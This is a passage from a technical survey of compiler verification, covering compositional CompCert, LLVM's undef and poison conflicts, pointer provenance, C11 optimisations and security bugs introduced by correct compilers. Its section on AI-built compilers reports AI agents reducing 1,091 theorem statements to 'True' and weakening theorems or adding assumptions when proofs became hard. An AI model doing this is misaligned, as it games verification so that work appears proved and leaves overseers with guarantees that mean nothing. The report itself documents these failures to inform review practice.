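Compositional CompCert drops the assumption that the same compiler compiles every module. Each module's proof divides memory into a part the module controls and a part that belongs to its surroundings. Outside code may change shared memory almost freely but must leave the module's private memory alone, and compiled modules give outside code the same guarantee.

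Optimisation is more limited once an address escapes. When a function passes a pointer to another module, it no longer has exclusive control of the memory reachable through that pointer. Later passes may still rearrange that memory, but they may not remove it, because the other module can access it.

By Song and colleagues' count, this generality increased the size of the passes' correctness proofs by 146%. Compositional CompCert also leaves out CompCert's front end and three optimisations: constant propagation, inlining and the removal of repeated calculations. Its model of linking isolates the effects of an assembly module that fails to restore registers it should have preserved, whereas on a real machine the caller would see the damaged values.

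CompCertM closes that gap by treating such violations of the calling convention as undefined behaviour. It also lets each pass keep its own memory relation, but unseen code must then preserve every relation that any pass uses. The passes' proofs grew by only 19%, and Song and colleagues added a new optimisation that removes private global variables the module writes but never reads. Zhang and colleagues object that anyone linking a library with the compiled code must show that the library respects relations designed for individual passes. This requirement exposes the compiler's internals, and a new optimisation can change it.

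Zhang and colleagues instead use one relation for the whole compiler. This Kripke relation describes how source and target memory correspond and how that correspondence may change during a call. Outside code must preserve memory that exists on only one side of the translation, such as an extra stack slot in the target or a source variable that the compiler has removed. They prove that every pass respects this relation, so the theorem connects C directly to assembly without reference to the intermediate languages.

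Some optimisations depend on further facts, which Zhang and colleagues state as explicit invariants. In one of their examples, an encryption module reads its key from a global constant, and an optimised version writes the key's value, 42, directly into an instruction. This is safe as long as every module preserves the invariant that constants do not change.

Refinement alone does not guarantee that a proof that a C module is *safe*, meaning that it never divides by zero or uses freed memory, carries over to the compiled module. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, show that the usual definition of safety fails here because it requires every state the module can reach to be safe, including states after calls to other modules, while the compiler's theorem assumes nothing about how those calls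 run.

Their replacement, *open safety*, requires a module to meet the other module's precondition when it calls out, and lets it rely on the postcondition when the call returns. While the module itself is running, an invariant private to it must hold at every step. Wu and colleagues proved that an existing extension of CompCert preserves open safety from C to assembly, with no change to the compiler.

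The test case was a hash map written partly in C and partly in Owlang, a small language modelled on Rust. Owlang's compiler rules out use of freed memory but not division by zero. The hash function divides by the size of the table, so its contract must require a nonzero size, and the C module must satisfy that requirement.

| Approach | What unseen code must do | Optimisations covered |
|---|---|---|
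| Kang and colleagues (SepCompCert) | Come from the same compiler | All of CompCert 2.4's, after the fix to value analysis |
| Appel and colleagues (Compositional CompCert) | Leave private memory alone | All but three, and none may remove memory whose address has escaped |
| Song and colleagues (CompCertM) | Preserve every memory relation that a pass uses | All of CompCert 3.5's, plus removal of unread variables |
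| Zhang and colleagues | Respect one memory relation and the stated invariants | All of CompCert 3.10's |
| Wu and colleagues (open safety) | Meet the conditions at each call | Those of the underlying compiler |

### What testing has found in CompCert and ordinary compilers

The best-known comparison used Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. Such a program should produce the same output under every correct compiler, so if the outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug. In 2011 Csmith's developers at the University of Utah reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. They also found bugs in CompCert, but in parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the front end. They then tested the development version of CompCert for about six CPU-years and found no case where it generated wrong code.

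Those numbers describe compilers from fifteen years ago, but people still rely on studies of this kind. The 2026 paper on nuclear safety systems cites such testing to support its claim that CompCert's bug rate is orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers.

*FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM from a 72-hour campaign, 79 of them in the front end, where the compiler reads the source. The bugs are crashes, failed internal checks and similar faults in the compilers themselves, and only 48 came from programs that compile. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often GCC or LLVM silently produces wrong code. The campaign did not include CompCert.

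The closest recent test that does include CompCert is by Wang and colleagues, who ported it from the proof assistant Rocq to another, Lean, in 2026. Among 22,062 test records, they found 37 discrepancies in program output. Two came from undefined behaviour, and the other 35 came from linking code that follows CompCert's conventions with functions compiled by GCC, which passes structures between functions differently. When one compiler handled both sides of the call, the results agreed across CompCert, the port, GCC and Clang, so each compiler followed its own convention consistently. SepCompCert's theorem would not apply to the mixed programs, since it assumes one compiler throughout.

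Other faults in CompCert have come from the boundary of its verified part. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly in the assembly text. It also mentions two pseudo-instructions that unproved code expanded into real ones, overwriting temporary registers in a way the formal model did not record. A proof that relied on those registers keeping their values would have held for the model but not for the machine.

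Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine what else has to be right for the compiler's proof to hold in practice. The proof assistant, Rocq, has had about one critical bug a year, though they think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally exploit one and so prove a faulty optimisation correct. They give more attention to the places where proved code calls ordinary code written in OCaml. Proofs in Rocq rely on a function always returning the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function can keep a hidden counter that changes its result between calls. In one of their examples, two identical calls are proved in Rocq to return equal numbers, but they return different numbers when the program runs.

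The verified compiler CompCert uses unproved OCaml code for register allocation, the choice of which variables to keep in registers. A checker that has been proved correct then examines each allocation and rejects incorrect ones. This technique, called translation validation, lets developers change the allocation algorithm without redoing the proof.

### Link-time optimisation

The approaches above all keep modules separate, so someone can replace one without recompiling the others. Link-time optimisation gives up that separation to make the program run faster. The compiler stores each module in its intermediate representation, and the optimiser then works on all of them together before producing the final program. It can inline a function from one file into another, or use a constant defined in one file to simplify the rest.

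Le, Sun and Su (2015), in *Randomized Stress-Testing of Link-Time Optimizers*, tested link-time optimisation in GCC and LLVM. Their tool, Proteus, starts from single-file programs made by Csmith or Orion. Orion alters existing programs in ways that should not affect the result, and inserts function calls into code that never runs to make the functions depend on one another in more complicated ways. Proteus then splits each program into several files, gives each file a random optimisation level, compiles them with link-time optimisation and compares the results.

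In eleven months, the team reported 37 bugs. Their conference slides break them down:

| | GCC | LLVM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Compiler crash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Linker error | 1 | 3 | 4 |

GCC's developers had fixed 11 of their 12 bugs by July 2015, and LLVM's had fixed none of their 25. Three-quarters of the bugs produced wrong code, which is more worrying than a crash because nobody gets a warning. But the totals don't show how many bugs arose from the optimiser's use of facts about another module. Some may be ordinary optimiser bugs triggered by the unusual combination of settings. The study is also more than a decade old, and both optimisers have changed since.

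A verified form of link-time optimisation is possible in principle. If engineers merge all the source files before compiling, CompCert's original whole-program theorem covers the result, however much one file's contents influence another's code. But as with the caller of `pick`, changing one file may invalidate the compiled code for the others, so the whole program has to be recompiled.

### Verified compilers written by AI systems

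The human work required for CompCert and its extensions used to be a strong reason not to build more verified compilers, but AI agents have greatly reduced the work needed. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. With human guidance, the agent wrote the entire proof, about 7,800 lines, in roughly 96 hours. Experts had needed several months for a similar pass, and the agent used their proof as a template. The theorem covers only programs that terminate. The agent proved a counterexample showing that the old method for programs that run for ever would not carry over.

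In Wang and colleagues' port of CompCert to Lean, one expert directed parallel agents for about six weeks, and they completed all 4,908 proof obligations. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

The project also showed that leaving theorem statements to agents is risky. In the first of eleven broad rounds of review, other agents compared the translation with the original and found 1,091 theorem statements reduced to `True`. Such theorems are trivial to prove and guarantee nothing, and the code containing them had compiled without errors. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its theorem, but somebody still has to check that the theorem is the right one.

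Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the compiler produce faster programs while keeping the correctness theorem. The agent added three optimisations with proofs: loop unrolling, path splitting and instruction scheduling. The scheduler swaps neighbouring instructions that do not affect each other. After the first instruction of a swapped pair runs, the source and target programs have done different work, so a simple matching relation between their states no longer holds. The agent's relation tracks the half-finished swap until both instructions have run and the states agree again.

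On 29 small programs, the improved compiler's code took 11.7% less time than the original CompCert's. In an earlier measurement, GCC's code took about 20% less time than CompCert's. The same model working on the Rocq version reduced running time by only 2.3% and added no new passes, but with one attempt in each language it is hard to say why the results differed. The limit on performance that Ye and colleagues describe remains, though an agent can now raise it in a day.

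Axon, a smaller compiler, avoids module boundaries because its source language has loops, conditions and arrays but no procedures, so a program cannot call code in another module. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote the compiler and its proofs from scratch in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The basic translation to assembly has a full proof. Each optimisation instead produces a certificate, and a checker that has been proved correct discards the optimisation if the certificate fails.

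Axon still had trouble at the boundary between layers. Its register allocator used `x18`, which macOS reserves on Arm processors. An ordinary test caught the error, but a correctness proof could easily have missed it because the formal model described the processor and not the operating system. Axon also models a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations that each round their result, while the hardware rounds only once, so its theorem describes slightly different arithmetic from the chip's. Rinard also saw the agent weaken a theorem or add assumptions when a proof became difficult.

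Solidus, a compiler from the investment firm Paradigm, does have to deal with outside code. It compiles programs for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs contracts on Ethereum and other blockchains. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* says that no human read or wrote a line of Solidus. People did decide which specification changes were acceptable, and they suggested a key change of approach. The work took over 1,700 hours of agent time, worth about $150,000 at list prices.

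The finished part translates Yul, an intermediate language, into EVM bytecode. The front end, which translates the contract language Solidity into Yul, did not exist when Paradigm announced the project, and Paradigm calls the whole project pre-alpha. The theorem is that the bytecode gives the same outputs as the Yul program on all inputs, apart from details such as memory layout and gas, the fee that the EVM charges for each operation. Other contracts can behave in any deterministic way. At first the agents spent days trying to prove the two programs equivalent in every concrete state of the outside world. The proof succeeded after people suggested assuming only that the same outside call returns the same result to both programs.

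Solidus also refuses some valid programs. Paradigm's *How it works* explains that if the depth of a recursion depends on the input, the compiler can't prove that the stack will not overflow, so it produces nothing. (Agents can also prove finished bytecode correct without relying on any compiler, as *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) shows.)

In July 2026 Paradigm opened Solidus to outside contributors, who may rewrite any pass or internal proof but not the main theorem or the definitions it depends on. An automatic check rejects submissions that leave gaps in proofs or add axioms. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) shows that the gas needed by a private set of test contracts fell from 90.7 million to 60.8 million in eight days, a reduction of 33%.

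The contest rewards changes to gas use, which the theorem does not cover. On the EVM, a contract can read how much gas remains and act on it, so it might return a different result if its caller is optimised to use less gas. The theorem appears to exclude this case by assuming that the same call returns the same result. Paradigm expects that some entries could exploit subtle gaps in the verification, and describes the contest partly as a way to find those gaps.

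## Optimisations that are sound alone and wrong together

The chaining rule lets a compiler's developers prove each optimisation pass correct separately, as long as the proofs agree on what the program means between passes. The manual for LLVM's language is written in ordinary English, and different passes have relied on different readings of it. Each pass can be correct under its own reading, but running them in sequence can change what a program does. Many of these disagreements concern operations that a correct program should never perform.

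### Undefined behaviour, undef and poison

Undefined behaviour is an operation to which the language assigns no meaning, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. In C, overflow of a signed number is undefined. A C compiler can therefore replace the first of these tests with the second, which saves an addition:

```
a + b > a
b > 0
```

If overflow wrapped round instead, the two tests would disagree when *a* is the largest possible number and *b* is 1.

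However, always treating overflow as undefined behaviour would prevent another useful optimisation. *Pointers Are Complicated II* (Jung, 2020) describes a loop that adds *i* + *j* to a total *n* times. Computing *i* + *j* once, before the loop, would avoid repeating the addition. But if *n* is 0, the original program never computes *i* + *j* and the optimised one does, so an overflow there would introduce undefined behaviour into a correct program.

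LLVM avoids this by deferring the problem. An overflowing addition merely gives poison, which does no harm unless the program goes on to use it in certain ways. Division by zero stays undefined at once, because it can make the processor stop the program. LLVM also has a second kind of meaningless value, undef. Each of these lines can produce one of the two:

```
%a = load i32, ptr %p            ; undef, if nobody has written to %p
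%b = add nsw i32 2147483647, 1   ; poison, because nsw rules out overflow
```

Undef stands for any value of its type, and it can be a different value each time the program uses it. Poison is stronger, and almost any arithmetic on it gives poison. LLVM needs poison to justify replacing *a* + *b* > *a* with *b* > 0 in the example above. If the overflowing sum were undef and *a* were the largest value of its type, the original comparison would be false, since no value is greater than *a*, but *b* > 0 would be true.

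Undef makes even simple algebra unsafe. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of replacing 2 · *x* with *x* + *x*, which is faster on some processors. If *x* is undef, 2 · *x* is always even, but the two uses of *x* in the sum can have different values and add up to an odd number. For the same reason, a program can check that an undef *k* is not zero, pass the check, and then divide by zero when it uses *k* again. LLVM used to move such divisions out of loops, but stopped after someone showed that this produced wrong machine code.

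### Loop unswitching and global value numbering

Lee and colleagues found a conflict between two textbook optimisations. Loop unswitching takes a test whose answer never changes and moves it out of a loop. Global value numbering (GVN) finds expressions that must have the same value and uses one in place of the others. Lee and colleagues show them on separate fragments, but a single loop can bring them together:

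```
i = 0
while i < n:
    if n == y:  a()
    else:       b()
    i = i + 1
```

Suppose *n* is 0 and *y* is poison, perhaps because an earlier pass moved an overflowing sum out of the loop. The loop never runs, so the program calls neither function.

Loop unswitching gives this:

```
i = 0
if n == y:
    while i < n:  a();  i = i + 1
else:
    while i < n:  b();  i = i + 1
```

The program now tests *n* == *y* even when the loop doesn't run, so here it branches on poison. Unswitching relies on such a branch picking a side arbitrarily. The change is then correct, because either loop would still run zero times.

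GVN then uses the fact that *n* and *y* are equal in the first half, and replaces *n* with *y* there:

```
i = 0
if n == y:
    while i < y:  a();  i = i + 1
else:
    while i < n:  b();  i = i + 1
```

GVN assumes that branching on poison is undefined behaviour. Under that assumption, a program without undefined behaviour reaches the first half only if *n* and *y* are ordinary equal numbers. But if the branch is an arbitrary choice, the program can enter the first half with *y* still poison and may call `a()` any number of times, even though the original program never called it.

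| If branching on poison is | Loop unswitching | GVN |
|---|---|---|
| an arbitrary choice | correct | wrong |
| undefined behaviour | wrong | correct |

Lee and colleagues cite two LLVM bug reports about this conflict. They write that LLVM's developers almost always fixed a fault once somebody showed that it led to wrong machine code, but did not resolve the underlying disagreement. A fix that disallowed too many existing optimisations would have been unacceptable.

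The proposed solution makes branching on poison undefined, which justifies GVN, and adds an instruction called `freeze` for unswitching. `freeze` turns poison into an arbitrary but fixed value and leaves ordinary values alone. Unswitching now has to write `if freeze(n == y)`, which is safe to execute even when the loop never runs. Passing the frozen test doesn't guarantee that *n* equals *y*, so GVN cannot make its replacement in this case.

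The prototype changed 578 lines of LLVM, and the compiled programs ran at most 1.6% faster or slower on a standard set of benchmarks. LLVM later adopted `freeze`, but using it for unswitching was harder. According to the code review on LLVM's site, developers at first reverted the fix because it hurt performance.

### Three pointer optimisations that print the wrong number

In a processor, a pointer is just a number that gives a memory address. In LLVM's language, a pointer also has *provenance*, which records the object it came from. A program may use a pointer derived from one object only to access that object, even if the pointer happens to contain another object's address. This lets the compiler infer that a write through the pointer leaves other objects unchanged, even before any memory addresses are determined.

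Jung's main example, which comes from a talk by Chung-Kil Hur, shows what happens when passes disagree about provenance. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
p = new array of 1 byte
q = new array of 1 byte, containing 0
ip = integer(p + 1)
iq = integer(q)
if ip == iq:
    write 10 to pointer(iq)
    print q[0]
```

Here `p + 1` is the address just after `p`. A program may calculate this address but may not read or write through it. If `q` lies directly after `p`, the program prints 10. Otherwise it prints nothing, and it can never print 0.

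1. Inside the `if`, `iq` and `ip` are equal, so the compiler replaces `iq` with `ip` and then with the definition of `ip`. This assumes that equal integers are interchangeable, so integers have no provenance.

```
    write 10 to pointer(integer(p + 1))
    print q[0]
```

2. The compiler removes the conversion to an integer and back. This assumes that the round trip returns exactly the same pointer, so the integer must have kept the pointer's provenance.

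```
    write 10 to p + 1
    print q[0]
```

3. The only write goes through a pointer derived from `p`, so the compiler concludes that `q` still contains 0. This assumes that pointers have provenance.

```
    write 10 to p + 1
    print 0
```

The program can now print 0. The three assumptions contradict each other, because integers cannot both have provenance and lack it.

Giving up any one of the passes would remove the contradiction. If integers had provenance, the first pass would be wrong, but so would simplifications as basic as *x* − *x* = 0. If nothing had provenance, the third pass would be wrong, and the compiler would lose most of its ability to determine which writes affect which objects. Jung would therefore give up the second pass, except in special cases. GCC's developers had made the same mistake as LLVM's.

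Miscompilation can also affect programmers who never convert pointers in unsafe ways. *Pointers, Alias & ModRef Analyses* (Sbirlea and Lopes, 2018) shows a safe Rust program that global value numbering (GVN) miscompiled. *Reconciling High-Level Optimizations and Low-Level Code in LLVM* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2018) proposed a precise model of LLVM's memory that fixed the known faults of this kind without making the generated code worse.

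### Optimisations that the C11 thread rules forbid

A memory model specifies which values a read may return when several threads share memory. The 2011 standards for C and C++ share a model known as C11. *Common Compiler Optimisations are Invalid in the C11 Memory Model* (Vafeiadis, Balabonski and colleagues, 2015) shows that this model forbids several changes that compilers routinely make and that it was meant to allow.

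Under C11, a program has undefined behaviour if two threads access an ordinary variable without synchronising and at least one of them writes to it. Atomic variables are exempt, and the cheapest kind, *relaxed* atomics, come with very few promises about order. In this program, *x* and *y* are relaxed atomics, *a* is ordinary, and all three start at 0:

```
thread 1:  a = 1
thread 2:  if x == 1:  if a == 1:  y = 1
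thread 3:  if y == 1:  x = 1
```

An ordinary read can return a value only from a write that happened before it, and thread 1's write does not happen before thread 2's read. Thread 2 can therefore only read *a* as 0, so it never sets *y*, and thread 3 never sets *x*. The program ends with *x* and *y* both 0.

Now suppose a compiler runs the first two threads one after the other:

```
thread 1:  a = 1;  if x == 1:  if a == 1:  y = 1
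thread 2:  if y == 1:  x = 1
```

The new version does not refine the old one, even though the change adds order and should be harmless. The program can now end with *x* and *y* both 1, which was impossible before. The change makes the write to *a* happen before the read of *a*, so the read can return 1. C11 then permits a circular execution in which thread 1 sets *y* because it read *x* as 1, and thread 2 sets *x* because it read *y* as 1. Programmers call such values "out of thin air".

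Similar cycles rule out moving an ordinary write into code protected by a lock. They even rule out choosing an order for evaluating the parts of an expression, which every compiler has to do.

Vafeiadis and colleagues knew of no modern processor that produces these cycles. Compiling the transformed program to x86, ARM or Power code in the standard way therefore gives correct results. But developers cannot write modular proofs that use C11 as the meaning of an intermediate language and verify each pass without considering the target processor. One repair forbids all such cycles and restores nearly all the intended optimisations. On ARM and Power, however, it requires an extra branch or a lightweight fence between every shared read and shared write, which slows relaxed atomics.

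The C++ standard still has no precise rule against these values. *C++ Lifetime-End Pointer-Zap and OOTA Progress* (2026) quotes the May 2026 draft, which says only that implementations "should" prevent them. This may matter little in practice. Stern, McKenney and colleagues write in *How to Avoid OOTA Without Really Trying* that they know of no case in a real C++ implementation.

LLVM also treats races differently from C11. Chakraborty and Vafeiadis explain in *Formalizing the Concurrency Semantics of an LLVM Fragment* that a race between an ordinary read and a write makes the behaviour of a C or C++ program undefined, whereas in LLVM the read returns undef. LLVM can therefore perform a read early, even where it might race, as long as nothing uses the result. Jung mentions a pair of optimisations in another paper on concurrency, one correct under LLVM's model and the other under C++'s, but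 no model makes both correct.

### How far LLVM had got by 2026

LLVM's developers have been gradually removing undef. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) reports that they eliminated 302 uses of it from LLVM's own code, or 58% of the total, in the five years between versions 10 and 21. Most of the remaining undef values come from reading uninitialised memory. Alive2 reports 136 miscompilations in LLVM's test suite, and 25 of these would be correct if undef did not exist.

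LLVM's developers knowingly keep some of the faults. Suppose a program sets a variable to *x* on one path and leaves it uninitialised on another. LLVM treats the variable as equal to *x* on both paths, since undef may stand for any value. This reasoning became invalid when LLVM introduced poison, because *x* might be poison, which is worse than undef. The developers keep the optimisation because it makes programs faster.

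Lobo and colleagues want loads of uninitialised memory to give poison instead of undef, which first requires two additions to LLVM's intermediate language. The first is a kind of load that freezes only the uninitialised bits. C programs can pack several small fields into one word of memory, and the compiler writes to one field by loading the whole word, changing some bits and storing it back. With an ordinary load, one uninitialised bit would make the whole word poison. The second addition is a *byte type* that holds raw memory, including the provenance of any pointer stored there. LLVM currently copies small blocks of memory as integers, which loses that provenance.

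On 20 programs, the byte type made the compiled code 0.8% slower on average and 4.4% slower in the worst case. Treating uninitialised memory as poison did not change the speed on average. The byte type fixed 11 of LLVM's faulty tests and 330 faults that Alive2 had reported in the graphics library Draco.

LLVM has begun to adopt parts of this design. The release notes for LLVM 23 list support for the byte type in one of its code generators. But in April 2026, LLVM's *Insert store undef when removing lifetime markers* introduced new uses of undef and triggered the project's automatic warning that undef is deprecated. In the discussion thread *Add nopoison attribute/metadata*, one developer argues that making uninitialised memory poison causes complications with no great answers.

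### The dispute over undefined behaviour

Compiler writers value undefined behaviour because it separates an operation from the check that makes it safe. Lee and colleagues give the example of Swift, where a program must stop if an addition overflows. When the compiler can prove that an addition will not overflow, it deletes the check and marks the addition as non-overflowing. Later passes can use the mark without repeating the proof. About one in eight additions in Swift's benchmarks is marked this way. On a 64-bit machine, treating overflow of a 32-bit loop counter as undefined can save an instruction in every iteration, which made one loop up to 39% faster.

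Regehr (2017), who co-wrote the paper, argues in a blog post of the same title that there is nothing inherently wrong with undefined behaviour as long as developers are not exposed to it.

C and C++ have hundreds of kinds of undefined behaviour, and people who write operating systems and similar software in C are exposed to it. Programmers often expect an operation to do whatever the processor does, so if a compiler deletes a check that relies on overflow, they think the compiler has broken a working program. Some of these checks are there for security. The resulting faults are hard to trace because they often appear long after the undefined operation.

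C and C++ treat a pointer as invalid once the program has freed the object it refers to. This is a particular problem for some algorithms that share data between threads, because they still need to handle such pointers. *C++ Lifetime-End Pointer-Zap and OOTA Progress* describes a proposed "bag-of-bits" pointer class, which its supporters hope to get into the C++29 standard.

The compiler writers' case is much stronger for undefined behaviour inside a compiler than for undefined behaviour in C. Swift and Rust show that a compiler can use undefined behaviour internally while giving programmers a safe language. For C, Lee and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that nobody understood well how much it speeds up real programs, and the 39% gain was for a single loop. Lobo and colleagues cite studies in which additional undefined behaviour sometimes made the generated code worse. The miscompiled Rust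 program also shows that programs in a safe language can still be miscompiled if the compiler's passes use different definitions of undefined behaviour.

### Combining many rewrites from an AI optimiser

An AI optimiser might propose thousands of small rewrites, each with its own proof. If every proof uses the same definition of the language, the chaining rule applies and the rewrites are safe in any order. But the proofs may come from different tools, which may use different definitions.

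For example, Trivet, the system in which a language model writes proofs for Lean to check, does not model undef, which Liao and colleagues left out because LLVM has deprecated it. Under Trivet's definition, replacing 2 · *x* with *x* + *x* is valid, so the language model should be able to prove it. In current LLVM, the replacement is wrong if *x* comes from uninitialised memory, and Alive2, which does model undef, should reject it. Both results would be correct for the semantics each tool uses. An optimiser that accepted any rewrite approved by either tool could therefore produce a wrong program even if every proof were correct.

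Testing rewrites in pairs would not reliably find such conflicts. In Jung's example, each of the three possible decisions about provenance rules out only one of the three passes. Any two passes are therefore consistent under some decision, and the contradiction appears only when all three run.

Comparing the first program with the last under a single definition would expose the conflict, whatever happened in between. To test their new rules, Lee and colleagues generated every three-instruction LLVM function on 2-bit numbers, then validated both individual passes and the full sequence that LLVM runs at a common optimisation setting. Checking the whole sequence may time out on larger programs, and it covers only the program being checked.

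Engineers can reuse proofs of single rewrites only if every proof uses the same definition of the language, including everything it leaves undefined. If that definition changes, they have to recheck the proofs. For example, the usual way of compiling a write to a C bit-field is correct if reading uninitialised memory gives undef, but wrong if it gives poison.

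## Secrets and timing: what a proof of equal output leaves out

When LLVM's passes disagree about undefined behaviour, the compiled program can do something that the source did not allow. But an optimiser can also remove a protection when every pass agrees on what the language means and every refinement proof holds. This problem takes its name from *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015). The compiler preserves what a program computes but loses a security guarantee that the programmer wrote into the source. Several of the optimisations discussed in the paper have formal proofs of correctness.

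### A deleted wipe, a deleted check and a timing leak

D'Silva and colleagues describe three classes of loss. In one, secret data stays in memory for too long. This function, simplified from theirs, reads a password and returns only its hash:

```
read the password into pwd
hash = sha1(pwd)
fill pwd with zeros
return hash
```

`pwd` is a local variable, and nothing reads it after the function fills it with zeros. The wipe is therefore deleted by dead store elimination, an optimisation that removes writes whose values are never read. In C's model of memory, a local variable ceases to exist when its function returns, so no well-defined program could detect the change. But on a real machine, the password stays in memory until something overwrites it. An attacker might find it in a memory dump or reach it through a fault in another part of the program.

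Other optimisations have similar effects. If the compiler copies this function into a long-running caller, the password may stay in memory for as long as the caller runs. A compiler can also reorder code so that the program loads a secret key before checking whether the user has permission to use it, and erases the key if the check fails.

The second class is the removal of security checks that rely on undefined behaviour. Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, give a short example with a signed 32-bit number:

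```
if offset + 10 < offset:
    abort
```

The programmer expects a large sum to wrap round. If `offset` is 2,147,483,647, most processors would compute the sum as −2,147,483,639, and the check would stop the program. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler treats the condition as always false and deletes the check. A theorem like Leroy's still holds, because it covers only source programs that cannot go wrong, and overflow counts as going wrong. The programmer could have avoided the problem by testing whether `offset` is greater than 2,147,483,637, which involves no overflow.

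The third class is side channels, such as timing. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte secret `a` with a guess `b` sent by an attacker:

```
diff = 0
for i from 0 to 15:
    diff = diff | (a[i] xor b[i])
return diff == 0
```

The loop always examines all 16 bytes. Once `diff` is nonzero it stays nonzero, so a compiler could make the loop stop at the first mismatch without changing the answer for any input. The running time would then depend on how many bytes at the start of the guess are right. An attacker who could measure that time precisely could find the bytes one at a time, with at most 256 guesses for each. That is at most 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 256¹⁶ without the leak.

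*Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case in Linux. A compiler made the kernel's memory comparison function return early, which could leak timing information from cryptographic code. The kernel's developers first changed the optimisation setting for that function. They later revised the fix because a future compiler might apply the same optimisation at the new setting.

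### Why refinement does not preserve secrecy

Refinement can fail to protect a secret even when the leak is in the output. Suppose a system holds a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. Write each possible run as a pair, with the secret first and the output second:

specification = {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)}

implementation = {(0,0), (1,1)}

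The implementation always outputs the secret. Every one of its runs is also a run of the specification, so it is a correct refinement. But anyone who sees the implementation output 1 knows that the secret is 1, whereas the specification can output 1 with either secret.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use a version of this example to explain what went wrong. An ordinary property is a set P of allowed runs, and a system with the set of runs T satisfies it when

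T ⊆ P.

If T′ refines T, then T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P, so refinement preserves every ordinary property. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of allowed systems, each of which is itself a set of runs. A system satisfies it when

T ∈ H.

Here the step from T to T′ fails, because H can contain a set without containing all its subsets. In the example, H contains the systems whose possible outputs are the same for both secrets, which includes the specification but not the implementation. No single run of the implementation breaks the rule. Mantel (2001) described it as well known that refinement does not in general preserve rules about information flow.

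Some hyperproperties survive refinement. If a rule says that every two runs must be alike in some way, removing runs cannot create a pair that breaks it. Clarkson and Schneider identify a class of hyperproperties that all survive, the safety hyperproperties. The secret-bit rule, however, requires certain runs to exist. If the system can output 0 when the secret is 0, it must also be able to output 0 when the secret is 1, and a refinement may remove that second run.

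Cryptographers usually protect code against timing attacks by following a rule about pairs of runs. *Constant-time* code may not let a secret affect which way a branch goes or which memory addresses the program accesses. (It may still take longer for a longer message, so the name is slightly misleading.) Blazy (2022), in *Semantic preservation of constant-time policies during compilation*, states the rule as a formula, which in simplified notation is

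public(s₁) = public(s₂)  ⇒  leak(s₁) = leak(s₂).

Here s₁ and s₂ are two starting states, and *leak* is the list of branch outcomes and memory addresses in the run that starts from a given state. If s₁ and s₂ differ only in their secrets, their lists must be identical.

Refinement would preserve this rule if a program's behaviour included its branches and the memory addresses it accesses. CompCert's theorem leaves them out, so the compiled program can have leaks that the source did not. Including every branch and address would prevent these leaks, but the compiler could then not remove a useless memory access or simplify a branch, and most optimisation would be impossible.

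### How often correct compilers create security bugs

Xu and colleagues made the most thorough search for such cases. They spent about 1,500 person-hours reviewing a selection of 1,601 GCC and LLVM bug reports and 3,226 Linux kernel patches. They counted only cases where the unoptimised code was secure and the compiler had followed the language specification.

Xu and colleagues found 122 bugs. In 60 of them, the compiler had deleted security-related code because it assumed, for example, that the program had no undefined behaviour. Another 21 let sensitive data remain after it was needed or leave the memory where it belonged, and 5 broke a timing guarantee. About half of the 122 could crash a program, and a fifth could leak information. Since the researchers picked the reports by keywords and categories, the numbers don't show how common these bugs are in ordinary software. None of the timing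 bugs and only two of the 21 sensitive-data bugs came from the compilers' own bug trackers. Xu and colleagues suspect that users know about this kind of behaviour and choose not to report it.

They also tested whether compiler settings could prevent the bugs they had reproduced. They counted a setting as effective if it prevented the bug or warned about it.

| Setting | GCC: bugs stopped or caught | GCC: slowdown | Clang: bugs stopped or caught | Clang: slowdown |
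|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | 9.7% | none (baseline) | 16.0% | none (baseline) |
| Selected optimisations restricted or off | 61.3% | 23.8% | 48.0% | 8.1% |
| Lowest optimisation level | 67.7% | 211.4% | 80.0% | 170.0% |

Even the lowest level misses some bugs, while making programs roughly three times slower.

*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger collection, but it is less useful for this question. It reviews 429 small C programs from GCC and LLVM bug reports and classifies 280 as security bugs introduced by the compiler. Its definition also includes ordinary compiler errors with security consequences, so many of the 280 may be cases where a correctness proof would have failed. Only eight mainly concern the handling of sensitive data.

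Oh and Kim looked for new cases with a tool called CISBFuzz. It makes small random changes to a program in LLVM's intermediate representation, compiles the result with and without optimisation, and runs both versions to look for differences. They made 340 variants from 34 starting programs, discarded 110 as broken and tested the other 230 for an hour each. They found 23 bugs in LLVM 18.

These 23 reports are weak evidence that real programs are in danger. In the main example, the tool replaced a variable in an overflow check with undef, and the optimiser then deleted the check. The original program had no undef there, and Oh and Kim acknowledge that compilers for actual languages may never produce such code. LLVM's maintainers closed all 23 as intended behaviour.

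### Compilers and constant-time cryptography

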